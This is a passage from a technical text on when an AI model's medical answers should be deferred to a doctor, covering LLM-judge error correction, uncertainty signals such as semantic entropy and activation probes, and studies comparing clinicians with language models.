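Suppose a doctor's replies to one class of question are acceptable 60% of the time and a handover costs 0.05. The model should then answer these questions itself only if more than 55% of its drafts are acceptable. In fact 50% are, so the rule should defer. But the grader passes 95% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable ones, so the share that appears acceptable is

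0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.575.

The apparent share is above 55%, so the rule wrongly keeps the whole class and loses an average of 0.05 of a grade per question. Grading more answers won't help, because the apparent share will still settle at 57.5%.

A strict grader has the opposite effect. Feng and colleagues found that exact matching rejected 42% of correct answers. At that rate, if the grader never accepts a wrong answer, a class with 90% acceptable answers appears to have 52%, and the same threshold sends the whole class to the doctor.

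If the operator knows how often the grader errs, the true share can be recovered:

true share = (apparent share − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The true-pass rate is the share of acceptable answers that pass, and the false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable answers that pass. In the example, (0.575 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.50. The formula corrects the estimated share of acceptable answers for a class of questions, but it doesn't identify which individual grades are wrong. About 17% of the answers that pass in this class are unacceptable.

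To estimate the two rates, people have to carefully grade a sample of the same answers that includes enough unacceptable ones. With 100 unacceptable answers, of which 20 pass, the 95% margin on the false-pass rate is about plus or minus eight percentage points. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 44% to 55%. The closer the two pass rates are, the more the division magnifies this uncertainty. If they are equal, the grades contain no information about quality and the formula divides by zero.

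In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an assistant that answers questions about surgery. Two physicians classified each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician where necessary. The judge received the question, the answer and approved clinical guidance, and used the same classification scheme.

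| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The judge passed 94.6% of correct answers (its true-pass rate) and 9.8% of wrong ones (its false-pass rate). It passed 71.1% of all answers, close to the physicians' 72.2%, because its 50 wrong rejections and 35 wrong passes nearly cancelled out. They would not cancel in every class of question. With the same error rates, a class with 30% correct answers would appear to have 35%, and a class with 95% would appear to have 90%. The weakest classes, which most need a doctor, would therefore appear more accurate than they are.

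The judge's error rates may also vary with the kind of question. It passed 9% of the incorrect answers to questions within the assistant's scope and 15% of the incorrect responses to messages outside it. The second figure comes from only 33 cases, so the difference may be due to chance, but an operator who uses the overall error rates to correct the results for each kind of question assumes that the rates don't differ between them.

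Some of the judge's "errors" were also differences in standards. Collaco and colleagues reviewed the 50 answers that the physicians accepted and the judge rejected. The judge rejected half of them for being incomplete or not specific enough, and another ten for giving a generic or overcautious instruction to seek emergency help.

The doctor's replies need grading too, and if the same grader assesses both sides with the same error rates, its leniency partly cancels out. In the earlier example, the doctor's 60% would appear as 65% and the model's 50% as 57.5%. The measured gap would be 7.5 points instead of 10, still more than the handover cost, so the rule would correctly defer. In general, the true gap is multiplied by the difference between the pass rates for correct and wrong answers, here 0.75. A true gap of 6 points would therefore appear as 4.5, and the rule would wrongly leave the question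 with the model unless the operator also multiplied the handover cost by 0.75.

This shortcut fails if the grader treats the doctor's writing differently from the model's. Collaco and colleagues warn that judges may prefer text from their own or a related model, and they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the assistant and the judge. The 9.8% false-pass rate they measured already includes any errors that the assistant and judge shared, but it applies only to the assistant's answers. They did not measure how the judge would grade a doctor's reply.

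### When raters disagree

So far we have assumed that each draft has a true grade, which the grader can get wrong. Suppose instead that four doctors grade one draft. If they all give it 0.5, they agree that it is half right. If two give it 1 and two give it 0, they disagree about whether to send it at all. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a rule trained on averages treats them alike. But in the first case the draft probably needs one more sentence, while in the second someone has to decide whose standard applies.

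Averaging across groups of raters can hide even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) used summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A weak judge is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since a judge 64 times larger did not close it and a panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarized. Merging the two sets of ratings would have produced one middling correlation that described neither group. A clinic would therefore need to decide whether doctors or patients set the grade before it chooses a judge.

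However, disagreement among people doesn't explain every judge's poor performance. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted items by how much the human raters agreed. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo fell short of the human baseline on every criterion, even where the raters agreed most. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Noise in the human ratings is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between those ratings and the ratings from the two judges tested.

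A judge's own uncertainty was at best weakly related to human disagreement when Wang and colleagues compared the spread of the judge's probabilities over possible scores with the spread of human ratings. On MT-Bench, a set of questions with human preferences between pairs of answers, the rank correlation for GPT-4o was between 0.19 and 0.27. On a second dataset with separate ratings for each quality, it was 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in ranks. The judge's uncertainty may help choose which answers get a second human rater, but it can't replace that rater.

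Asking the judge to reason before scoring narrowed the spread of its scores. When GPT-4o scored single MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who wants to use that spread should probably have the judge score first.

### Trust or Escalate

A judge that is sometimes unreliable can decline to grade the cases where it isn't likely to agree with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops this approach for judges that choose the better of two answers.

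Their method starts with a confidence signal called simulated annotators. They take, for example, five human annotators and collect five labelled examples from each. They then prompt the judge with the new pair of answers five times, each time after a different annotator's examples, and it gives a probability for each answer being the better one. The method averages these probabilities for each answer and uses the higher average as the confidence, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

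On a set of general chat questions, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement with people, from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels reduced it to 0.113, so most of the gain must have come from averaging over several prompts and not from imitating individual people. The real labels mattered more on summaries, where the error fell from 0.196 to 0.079 with random labels and to 0.039 with real ones.

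The next step is to set the threshold using pairs for which the human preference is known, 500 of them in the main experiments. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement that allows for the small sample. It stops before this limit exceeds what the operator will tolerate. (This is a form of risk control, which also applies to deferral thresholds.)

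If the operator asks for 85% agreement with people at 90% confidence, the guarantee is that for at least 90% of the calibration samples the operator could have drawn, the judge will agree with people on at least 85% of the pairs it chooses to judge. This rate is an average over those pairs, so it doesn't ensure agreement on any particular pair. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration pairs.

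The judges form a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and if that model's confidence is also below its own threshold, to GPT-4-turbo. If all three fall below their thresholds, the pair gets no verdict.

Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users chose between two models' answers. GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with the human choice on about 78% of pairs. The table shows the results for an 85% target over 1,000 random splits of the data.

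| Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo with an uncalibrated threshold of 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Full cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The uncalibrated threshold failed almost every time because the judge was overconfident. In the full cascade, the two cheaper models made more than 80% of the judgments. Prompting each judge five times made the whole procedure cost 2.8 times as much as one pass of GPT-4-turbo over every pair. With one prompt per judge, the procedure cost about two thirds as much as that single pass, and the cascade still judged 60.9% of the pairs.

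Despite the title, the method escalates only to stronger models, and it did not send the remaining 37% of pairs to a person. People may also find those pairs harder. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human votes on each pair, an average of 90% of voters sided with the majority on the pairs the method judged, compared with 82% on the pairs it didn't. A system that sent the remaining pairs to one person would therefore get labels that other people would dispute more often. Each of the main Chatbot Arena labels also came from one person, so "agreement with humans" there means agreement with a single vote.

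### Searching for evidence before asking a person

Badshah and colleagues apply the same idea to single answers to factual questions, which is closer to what a deferral system has to grade. Their judge is given a question and an answer, with no reference, and returns true or false. If the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false" are far enough apart, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the gap is then below a second threshold, the system flags the answer for human review. Badshah and colleagues did not carry out this review and left the flagged answers out.

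They tested four judges on answers from two models to four sets of 2,000 questions. Without searching, Qwen3-8B could judge 5% of its own answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, at a tolerated error rate of 20%. With the search step, it could judge 74%. Much of the gain seems to come from the change of prompt, because a control that used the second prompt but left the space for evidence empty reached 57%. A stricter calculation that allows for the many pairs of thresholds tried lowers the 74% to 30%.

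A 20% error rate is also too high for many uses. At an error rate of 5%, the judges in the main experiments could accept at most 21% of the answers on any of the four sets, and usually far fewer. Badshah and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether its own verdicts were right. Using those predictions, it could accept 71% of the answers on PopQA but at most 2% on each of the other three sets, so people would still have to review nearly all of those answers.

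The error guarantee depends on the labels used for calibration. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B produced these labels by comparing answers with reference answers, so the method limits how often the judge disagrees with that model, not how often a person would find the judge wrong. The choice of labels also greatly affected the amount of human work. On one set of questions from real web searches, with a tolerated error rate of 15%, Qwen3-14B could judge 56% of the answers when calibrated with Qwen2.5-7B's labels. With labels from exact match or token F1, it could judge none, because every correct but reworded answer it accepted counted as a mistake.

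## Signals that a model's answer may be poor

A deferral rule has to estimate the quality of a model's answer from a confidence signal, because nobody has graded the answer yet. Researchers usually score such a signal by its AUROC, the probability that it indicates lower confidence for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has one of 0.5.

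### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and picks each from a list of candidates with probabilities. The probability of a whole answer with T tokens is the product

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The model computes token probabilities anyway, so using them as a signal takes almost no extra compute. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a paper on machine translation, notes that closed models often return these probabilities, but not every provider does.

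The product of an answer's token probabilities falls with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and forty give 0.015, so a threshold on the product would defer long answers regardless of quality. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities, but an average can miss a single uncertain word. Suppose a 20-token draft tells a patient to stop the eye drops after four weeks. If the model gave "weeks" a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.98, the average corresponds to 0.92 per token, which looks safe. Using the lowest token probability instead would catch "weeks", but it would also flag a harmless choice between "can" and "may". More generally, a low token probability may reflect a choice of wording rather than uncertainty about the content, as when a model splits its probability between "four weeks" and "a month".

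In models that write out their reasoning before answering, longer reasoning can signal a wrong answer. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three such open models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. The median length of the reasoning before wrong answers was 1.3 to 4.8 times that before right answers, depending on the set of questions. The number of tokens alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, as good as most signals built from probabilities. Among outputs of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance (0.5).

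Braun and colleagues also made Gemma 4 count to numbers as high as 20,000 before giving an answer it had already chosen, such as "white" for the colour of snow. The answer never changed, but summed uncertainty scores rose with every added number, and averaged scores fell towards the low uncertainty of counting. Letting a model reason for longer may therefore change how many questions go to the doctor without changing the quality of the drafts.

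### Agreement among repeated samples

Measuring agreement among sampled answers requires only their text, so it works with any model, but the model must generate a full answer for each sample. The simplest measure, self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

With free text, a program first has to decide which answers are the same. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues brought to *Nature* in 2024, uses an entailment model for this. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of samples in group k, then

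semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a patient asks when to stop the eye drops, and ten sampled answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the last three answers all differed, self-consistency would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94. The table applies the formula to other cases.

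| Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "four weeks", with two other periods | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| The right period ten times | 10 | 0 |
| The same wrong period ten times | 10 | 0 |
| Ten different yoga postures, all suitable | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |
| Ten different guesses at a blood sugar target | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy measures inconsistency, which is only sometimes a sign of error. If the system deferred answers with entropy above 0.5 nats, it would send the patient the wrong period and defer the yoga question, even though any of the ten drafts for that question would have been fine.

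The yoga question has several good answers, whereas the blood sugar question has only one, which the model doesn't know. Researchers call the first kind of variation aleatoric (inherent in the data) and the second epistemic (reducible with more information). In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) caution that this division is a convention, since the same variation can count as either depending on the model and the information it receives.

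A model's answers to a question may vary because several answers are good or because the model is guessing. Comparing them with a second model's answers can help to distinguish these cases. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds to one model's entropy a measure of how far its answers differ in meaning from those of other models. This added term is small if a second model suggests much the same range of answers, such as the same postures. If both models are guessing at a patient's target, they will probably guess differently, which makes the term large. The combined signal beat self-consistency alone across a wide range of models and datasets, but it can still understate uncertainty when the models learned from similar data and share the same false belief.

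### Errors that repeat

The case in the third row of the table, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, is not rare. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore harder to catch by sampling.

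Tan and colleagues then tested several signals on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each kind of error with the same number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-judged probability of being true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
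| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero by definition, and no correct answer can have less, so semantic entropy could hardly have done better on these errors. The two classifiers in the table were trained on the other set of questions, and the change of subject lowered their scores somewhat.

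In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use entropy to decide whether to answer or abstain. They gave four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions in open form). Another model judged whether the short answers were right. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold could separate them.

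To remedy this, they added a classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. A second small model then combined that prediction with the semantic entropy. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy alone, then that of the combination.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
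| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

Adding the classifier to the average token probability raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but adding it to semantic entropy raised it in only 5. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps, which is true for the entropy measures that take less compute. Each test used about 150 questions, so most of the small differences could be chance, but the drop for Ministral on MedicalQA is large. One likely reason is that the second model was trained on the same answers as the classifier, which made the classifier seem more reliable than it was on new questions.

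Phillips and colleagues also got mixed results when they set the threshold to meet a target error rate between 5% and 30%. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the actual error rate missed the target by an average of 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy and 5.7 with the combination. For Qwen on BioASQ, the average miss was 19.7 points with semantic entropy and 38.9 with the combination. The evidence that entropy leaves confident errors undetected is much stronger than the evidence that the combination fixes this problem.

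### Confidence that the model states

An operator can also ask the model how confident it is. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) distinguishes a one-stage prompt, where the model gives its answer and confidence together, from a two-stage prompt, which asks for the confidence afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that confidence stated before any reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. Asking before the model reasons could avoid drafting an answer that a human will replace, but an estimate made afterwards can take the draft into account.

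A variant called P(True) uses a probability instead of a stated number. The operator shows the model the question and its own draft, asks whether the draft is (A) true or (B) false, and computes

P(True) = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

from the probabilities of the next token. This needs access to token probabilities and one more pass through the model. In the tests by Braun and colleagues, that pass took 0.3 seconds, compared with at least 55.6 seconds for the ten extra answers that semantic entropy required. P(True) performed poorly there, with an average AUROC of 0.57.

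Stated confidence has improved in some models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It graded the models by Brier score, where lower is better and random guesses stated at 25% confidence score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing.

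A model can get a good (low) Brier score by being accurate, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Had it stated 83% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so its score of 0.103 reflects some ability to tell which of its answers were right. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for a constant 70.5%. The volunteer was less accurate than the Gemini model but better at telling which answers were wrong, although one person is too small a sample for a firm comparison.

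The confidence levels that models state tend to cluster, as well as being too high. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's fell near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so moving a threshold from 40% to 70% would hardly change which questions it defers. Prompt design substantially changed calibration in earlier work cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who note that a stated percentage may partly reflect how the model follows instructions. Training can also change calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it made a model that had been confidently wrong uncertain when wrong.

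### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A classifier, or probe, estimates from these whether the answer is correct. The simplest is a logistic regression,

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations at one token and one layer, and w and b are weights learned from graded answers. It needs access to the model's internals and usually hundreds of graded answers, but once trained it adds almost no cost. Some probes learn to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, which avoids the repeated sampling. In the tests by Phillips and colleagues, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy itself.

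Probes are good at finding errors in answers to questions like those they trained on, but much of that success can come from recognising the type of task rather than the error itself. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported statements in models' outputs on three tasks, which were answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the texts written from structured data contained unsupported statements, compared with about half of the other outputs. Flagging every text written from structured data gave an AUROC of 0.71, while the leading detector, which uses the model's attention and activations, had 0.73 to 0.75.

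Dubanowska and colleagues then tested their own probes on a different dataset. A logistic regression trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages. A hospital that trained a probe on questions about cataracts and used it on questions about glaucoma might see a smaller fall, but it would need graded answers about glaucoma to find out.

Braun and colleagues found that probes on newer models kept more of their predictive power on other sets of questions. They trained logistic regressions and small networks on one set and tested them on three others. The average AUROC was 0.75 to 0.82 on new questions from the same set and 0.60 to 0.69 on the others. A simpler probe, which uses only the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, scored 0.70 to 0.77 on the same set and 0.69 to 0.73 on the others. It probably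 lost less partly because it fits fewer details of the training questions.

U-Lens requires no graded answers. It finds the directions in the model's activations that correspond to words expressing doubt and subtracts those for words expressing certainty. When the model finishes reasoning, U-Lens measures how closely the activations match the result and multiplies that by the average uncertainty over tokens. It also gives a reading for each token, which could show where in a long answer the doubt arises.

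When the answering model's internals are unavailable, a probe can use the activations of a second model that processes the same question and answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes this approach, with an "observer" as the second model. On RAGTruth, its probe scored 0.894 over all outputs together and 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks, so differences between tasks explain only a small part of its success. But each probe works with only one observer, one layer and one numeric precision, and nearly all the evidence comes from RAGTruth.

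### Agreement between different models

A second model can also supply a signal without any probe. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through another model and compute how improbable that model finds it:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the second model's probability for each token of the answer. In their example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. It was confident, but Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which exposed the error. The second model doesn't write anything, so this costs one pass. Its token probabilities have to be available.

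On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token uncertainty. On TriviaQA, the result depended on the pair of models. When Llama-3-8B answered from a supplied passage and Qwen2.5-7B checked the answers, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. The signal may also weaken in longer text, because perplexity averages over tokens. If the second model gives the wrong year, "1942", a probability of 0.05, a one-token answer has a perplexity of 20. In a ten-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.5, close to the 1.1 it would be if the year were correct and also had a probability of 0.9.

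The approach relies on different models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That explains why the second model's activations helped so much in their table. Copies of a single model lack this advantage, and Nguyen and colleagues found that even their disagreement becomes less useful once they have read the same report.

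For free text, the most direct test of agreement as a deferral signal comes from Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*. Several small models answer the same question, and a program measures how similar each pair of answers is. Each answer's score is its average similarity to the others:

signal = highest of these average similarities

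Suppose three translations have similarities of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.4 between the first and third, and 0.5 between the second and third. The first translation's average similarity to the other two is 0.65, the second's is 0.70 and the third's is 0.45. The signal is the highest average, 0.70. If it is above the threshold, the system returns the second translation. Otherwise, it defers to a larger model, Llama3.1-70B, rather than to a person.

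The next table shows the quality of the system's output, averaged over all possible shares of deferred questions. Translations and summaries have graded scores for similarity to a reference. The scores in the other two rows are counts of right answers.

| Task | Agreement between models | Best token probability, one model | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, French to English | 0.7470 | 0.7454 | 0.7438 |
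| Summaries of news articles | 0.2635 | 0.2607 | 0.2580 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.8353 | 0.8217 | 0.8053 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.7720 | 0.7741 | 0.7303 |

On translation and summaries, agreement improved on random deferral by about twice as much as token probability did, though both gains were small. Some of agreement's gain came from having several drafts to choose from, an advantage that a simpler experiment removes. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote every German-to-French translation that the system kept, and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B's translations were used only to measure agreement. Average quality was 0.631 with deferral based on agreement, compared with 0.626 using the larger model's token probability and 0.613 with random deferral. A model that translates worse can still help identify which translations need replacing.

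On TriviaQA, token probability was a slightly better signal than agreement between the small models. Answers there are one to three tokens long, and most of the small models often got them wrong, so their disagreements were not very informative. On a second set of summaries, no signal was much better than random deferral, which Soiffer and colleagues attribute partly to grading against a single reference summary. When they regraded some outputs without references, in systems limited to 40% of the large model's computation, agreement and token probability tied on summaries, and agreement scored only 0.001 higher on translation.

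### How the signals compare

Braun and colleagues ran most of these signals on the same answers. The table gives each signal's average AUROC over their three models and four sets of questions, first for all answers and then among answers of similar length. It also gives the time each signal adds per answer, beyond the time to write the answer, for Gemma 4 on one fast graphics processor.

| Signal | All answers | Similar length | Extra time |
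|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 | under 0.001 s |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 | under 0.001 s |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.3 s |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 | at least 55.6 s |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 | under 0.001 s |

Token entropy here is the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens. Its average did about as well as semantic entropy with a tiny fraction of the computation. This comparison probably understates the value of semantic entropy for free text, because different wordings of the same answer cause little trouble on three of the four question sets. Two of those were multiple choice, and one was mathematics with a single final answer. U-Lens scored highest, but with an AUROC of 0.71 it would still rank a wrong answer as safer than a right one in 29% of pairs.

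The ranking of the signals also changed with the model. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 on Qwen3.5 but 0.61 on Magistral, where the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.68. An operator who replaces the language model should therefore compare the signals again.

Signals that need no training, such as token probability, semantic entropy and agreement between models, carry over to a new subject more easily than probes because they have no learned weights to go out of date. Soiffer and colleagues stress this advantage for agreement, which also works when a provider updates a model without notice. But the threshold for deferring may still need to change. If a new prompt asks for longer answers, sampled answers will differ in more details, and the same semantic entropy may then correspond to better or worse answers than before.

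There is much less evidence that these signals work for graded answers. Most of these studies used right-or-wrong labels both to score their signals and to train their probes. The translation and summary results of Soiffer and colleagues are the main evidence that a signal can also predict degrees of quality. Even a signal that ranks answers well is not enough for the rule that compares the model with the human, because that rule needs an expected grade. The operator has to convert an entropy of, say, 0.80 nats into a grade, for example by averaging the grades of past answers with similar entropy. A probe could instead learn to predict the grade directly, which would put its predictions on the right scale for the subjects it trained on.

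Even a perfect estimate of the model's grade would not show how well a human would do. The entropy can be 2.30 nats both when the answer is in a patient's record and when the question is too vague for anyone to answer, but a doctor can help only in the first case. U-Lens may help distinguish these cases because it has separate readings for ambiguity and missing information, and a person with access to the record could supply what is missing. Braun and colleagues did not test whether people do better on questions with a high missing-information reading.

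## How well the human answers after a handover

Deferral improves an answer only if the human does better than the model on that question, so the expected-grade rule requires an estimate of h, the human's expected grade. The most direct evidence comes from two studies in Rwanda and Kenya, where clinicians and language models answered the same open questions and experts graded both.

### Clinicians and models on the same questions

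In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues had 101 Rwandan community health workers record questions about typical patients. General practitioners, senior nurses and five language models wrote answers. Expert raters scored the answers to 506 of the questions on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5. The best model, Gemini-2, averaged 4.49 and beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, or about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43, and a model's cost less than half a cent.

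*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kenya, used 507 cases written by nurses. Fifty-one medical graduates wrote the human answers. Six family physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, worked in pairs to rate these answers and those of five models, without knowing who or what had written each one. When two raters differed by one point, the lower score counted. The table shows some of the average ratings, where 5 is the best score on every criterion.

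| Criterion | Clinicians | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omits little of importance | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains little that is irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Free of demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

Part of the gap comes from length. Rutunda and colleagues note that their raters seemed to prefer the models' structured, comprehensive answers to the clinicians' brief ones. The Rwandan general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content and only 3.38 for including what was important. But brevity can't easily explain why the Kenyan clinicians also scored worse on harm.

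More than half of the clinicians in the Kenyan study had less than a year's experience, which Mwaniki and colleagues say is typical of many primary care clinics in Kenya. A hospital that defers to senior doctors would probably get better answers, perhaps closer to what the raters would have written. But the clinicians worked outside their shifts and took 10 to 15 minutes per case, and Mwaniki and colleagues discarded 231 poor or incomplete human answers before drawing their sample. A doctor who answers messages between appointments may do worse than they did.

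Written cases also leave out much of what a person can add. The clinicians couldn't examine the patient, open a record or ask follow-up questions. In Rwanda, nurses screened the questions first and rejected 1,534 of 7,143, on grounds that included missing information. That screening removes many of the questions that would be hardest for a deferral system, and cases like question A in the earlier example, where the doctor's only advantage was access to a record the model couldn't open.

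### What an average gap leaves open

Suppose a model and a doctor both answer 100 questions. On 90 of them, the model scores an average of 0.90 and the doctor 0.65. On the other ten, the model averages 0.40 and the doctor 0.70. Overall, the model averages 0.85 and the doctor about 0.66, a gap close to the Rwandan one. But with a deferral penalty of 0.05 per question, handing over the ten questions raises the total score from 85 to 87.5. A large average gap rules out deferring every question, but there may still be a few that the doctor should answer.

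The Rwandan general practitioners' highest topic average was 3.99, for water, sanitation and hygiene. Gemini-2 averaged 4.32 on that topic, which was its weakest. The nurses' highest topic average, 4.08 for maternal and newborn health, was also below the model's lowest. A rule based only on topic would therefore never defer to either group. Clinicians may still have answered some individual questions better than the model, but finding those questions would require comparing the answers one question at a time.

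People may also do worse than their own average on deferred questions, because what is hard for a model is often hard for a person. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing), for which a classifier had predicted the causes. Clinicians working without the classifier made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time on cases where it was mostly right, but 62% of the time where it was mostly wrong. An operator who used the clinicians' average over all cases as h would therefore overestimate h on the cases most in need of deferral. Handing over those cases would still have been correct, since the classifier's accuracy on them was only about 10%.

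### Estimating the human's grade from past answers

The simplest estimate of h is the average grade of the doctor's past replies to the same type of question. The difficulty is that there may be few of them. Suppose a doctor averages 0.80 overall but 0.60 on five questions about eye drops. If single grades have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% margin on that second average is about plus or minus 0.22, so the doctor may be no worse on eye drops than on anything else. A standard statistical remedy is to pull the average for the type towards the overall average:

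estimate = (n × average for the type + k × overall average) ÷ (n + k)

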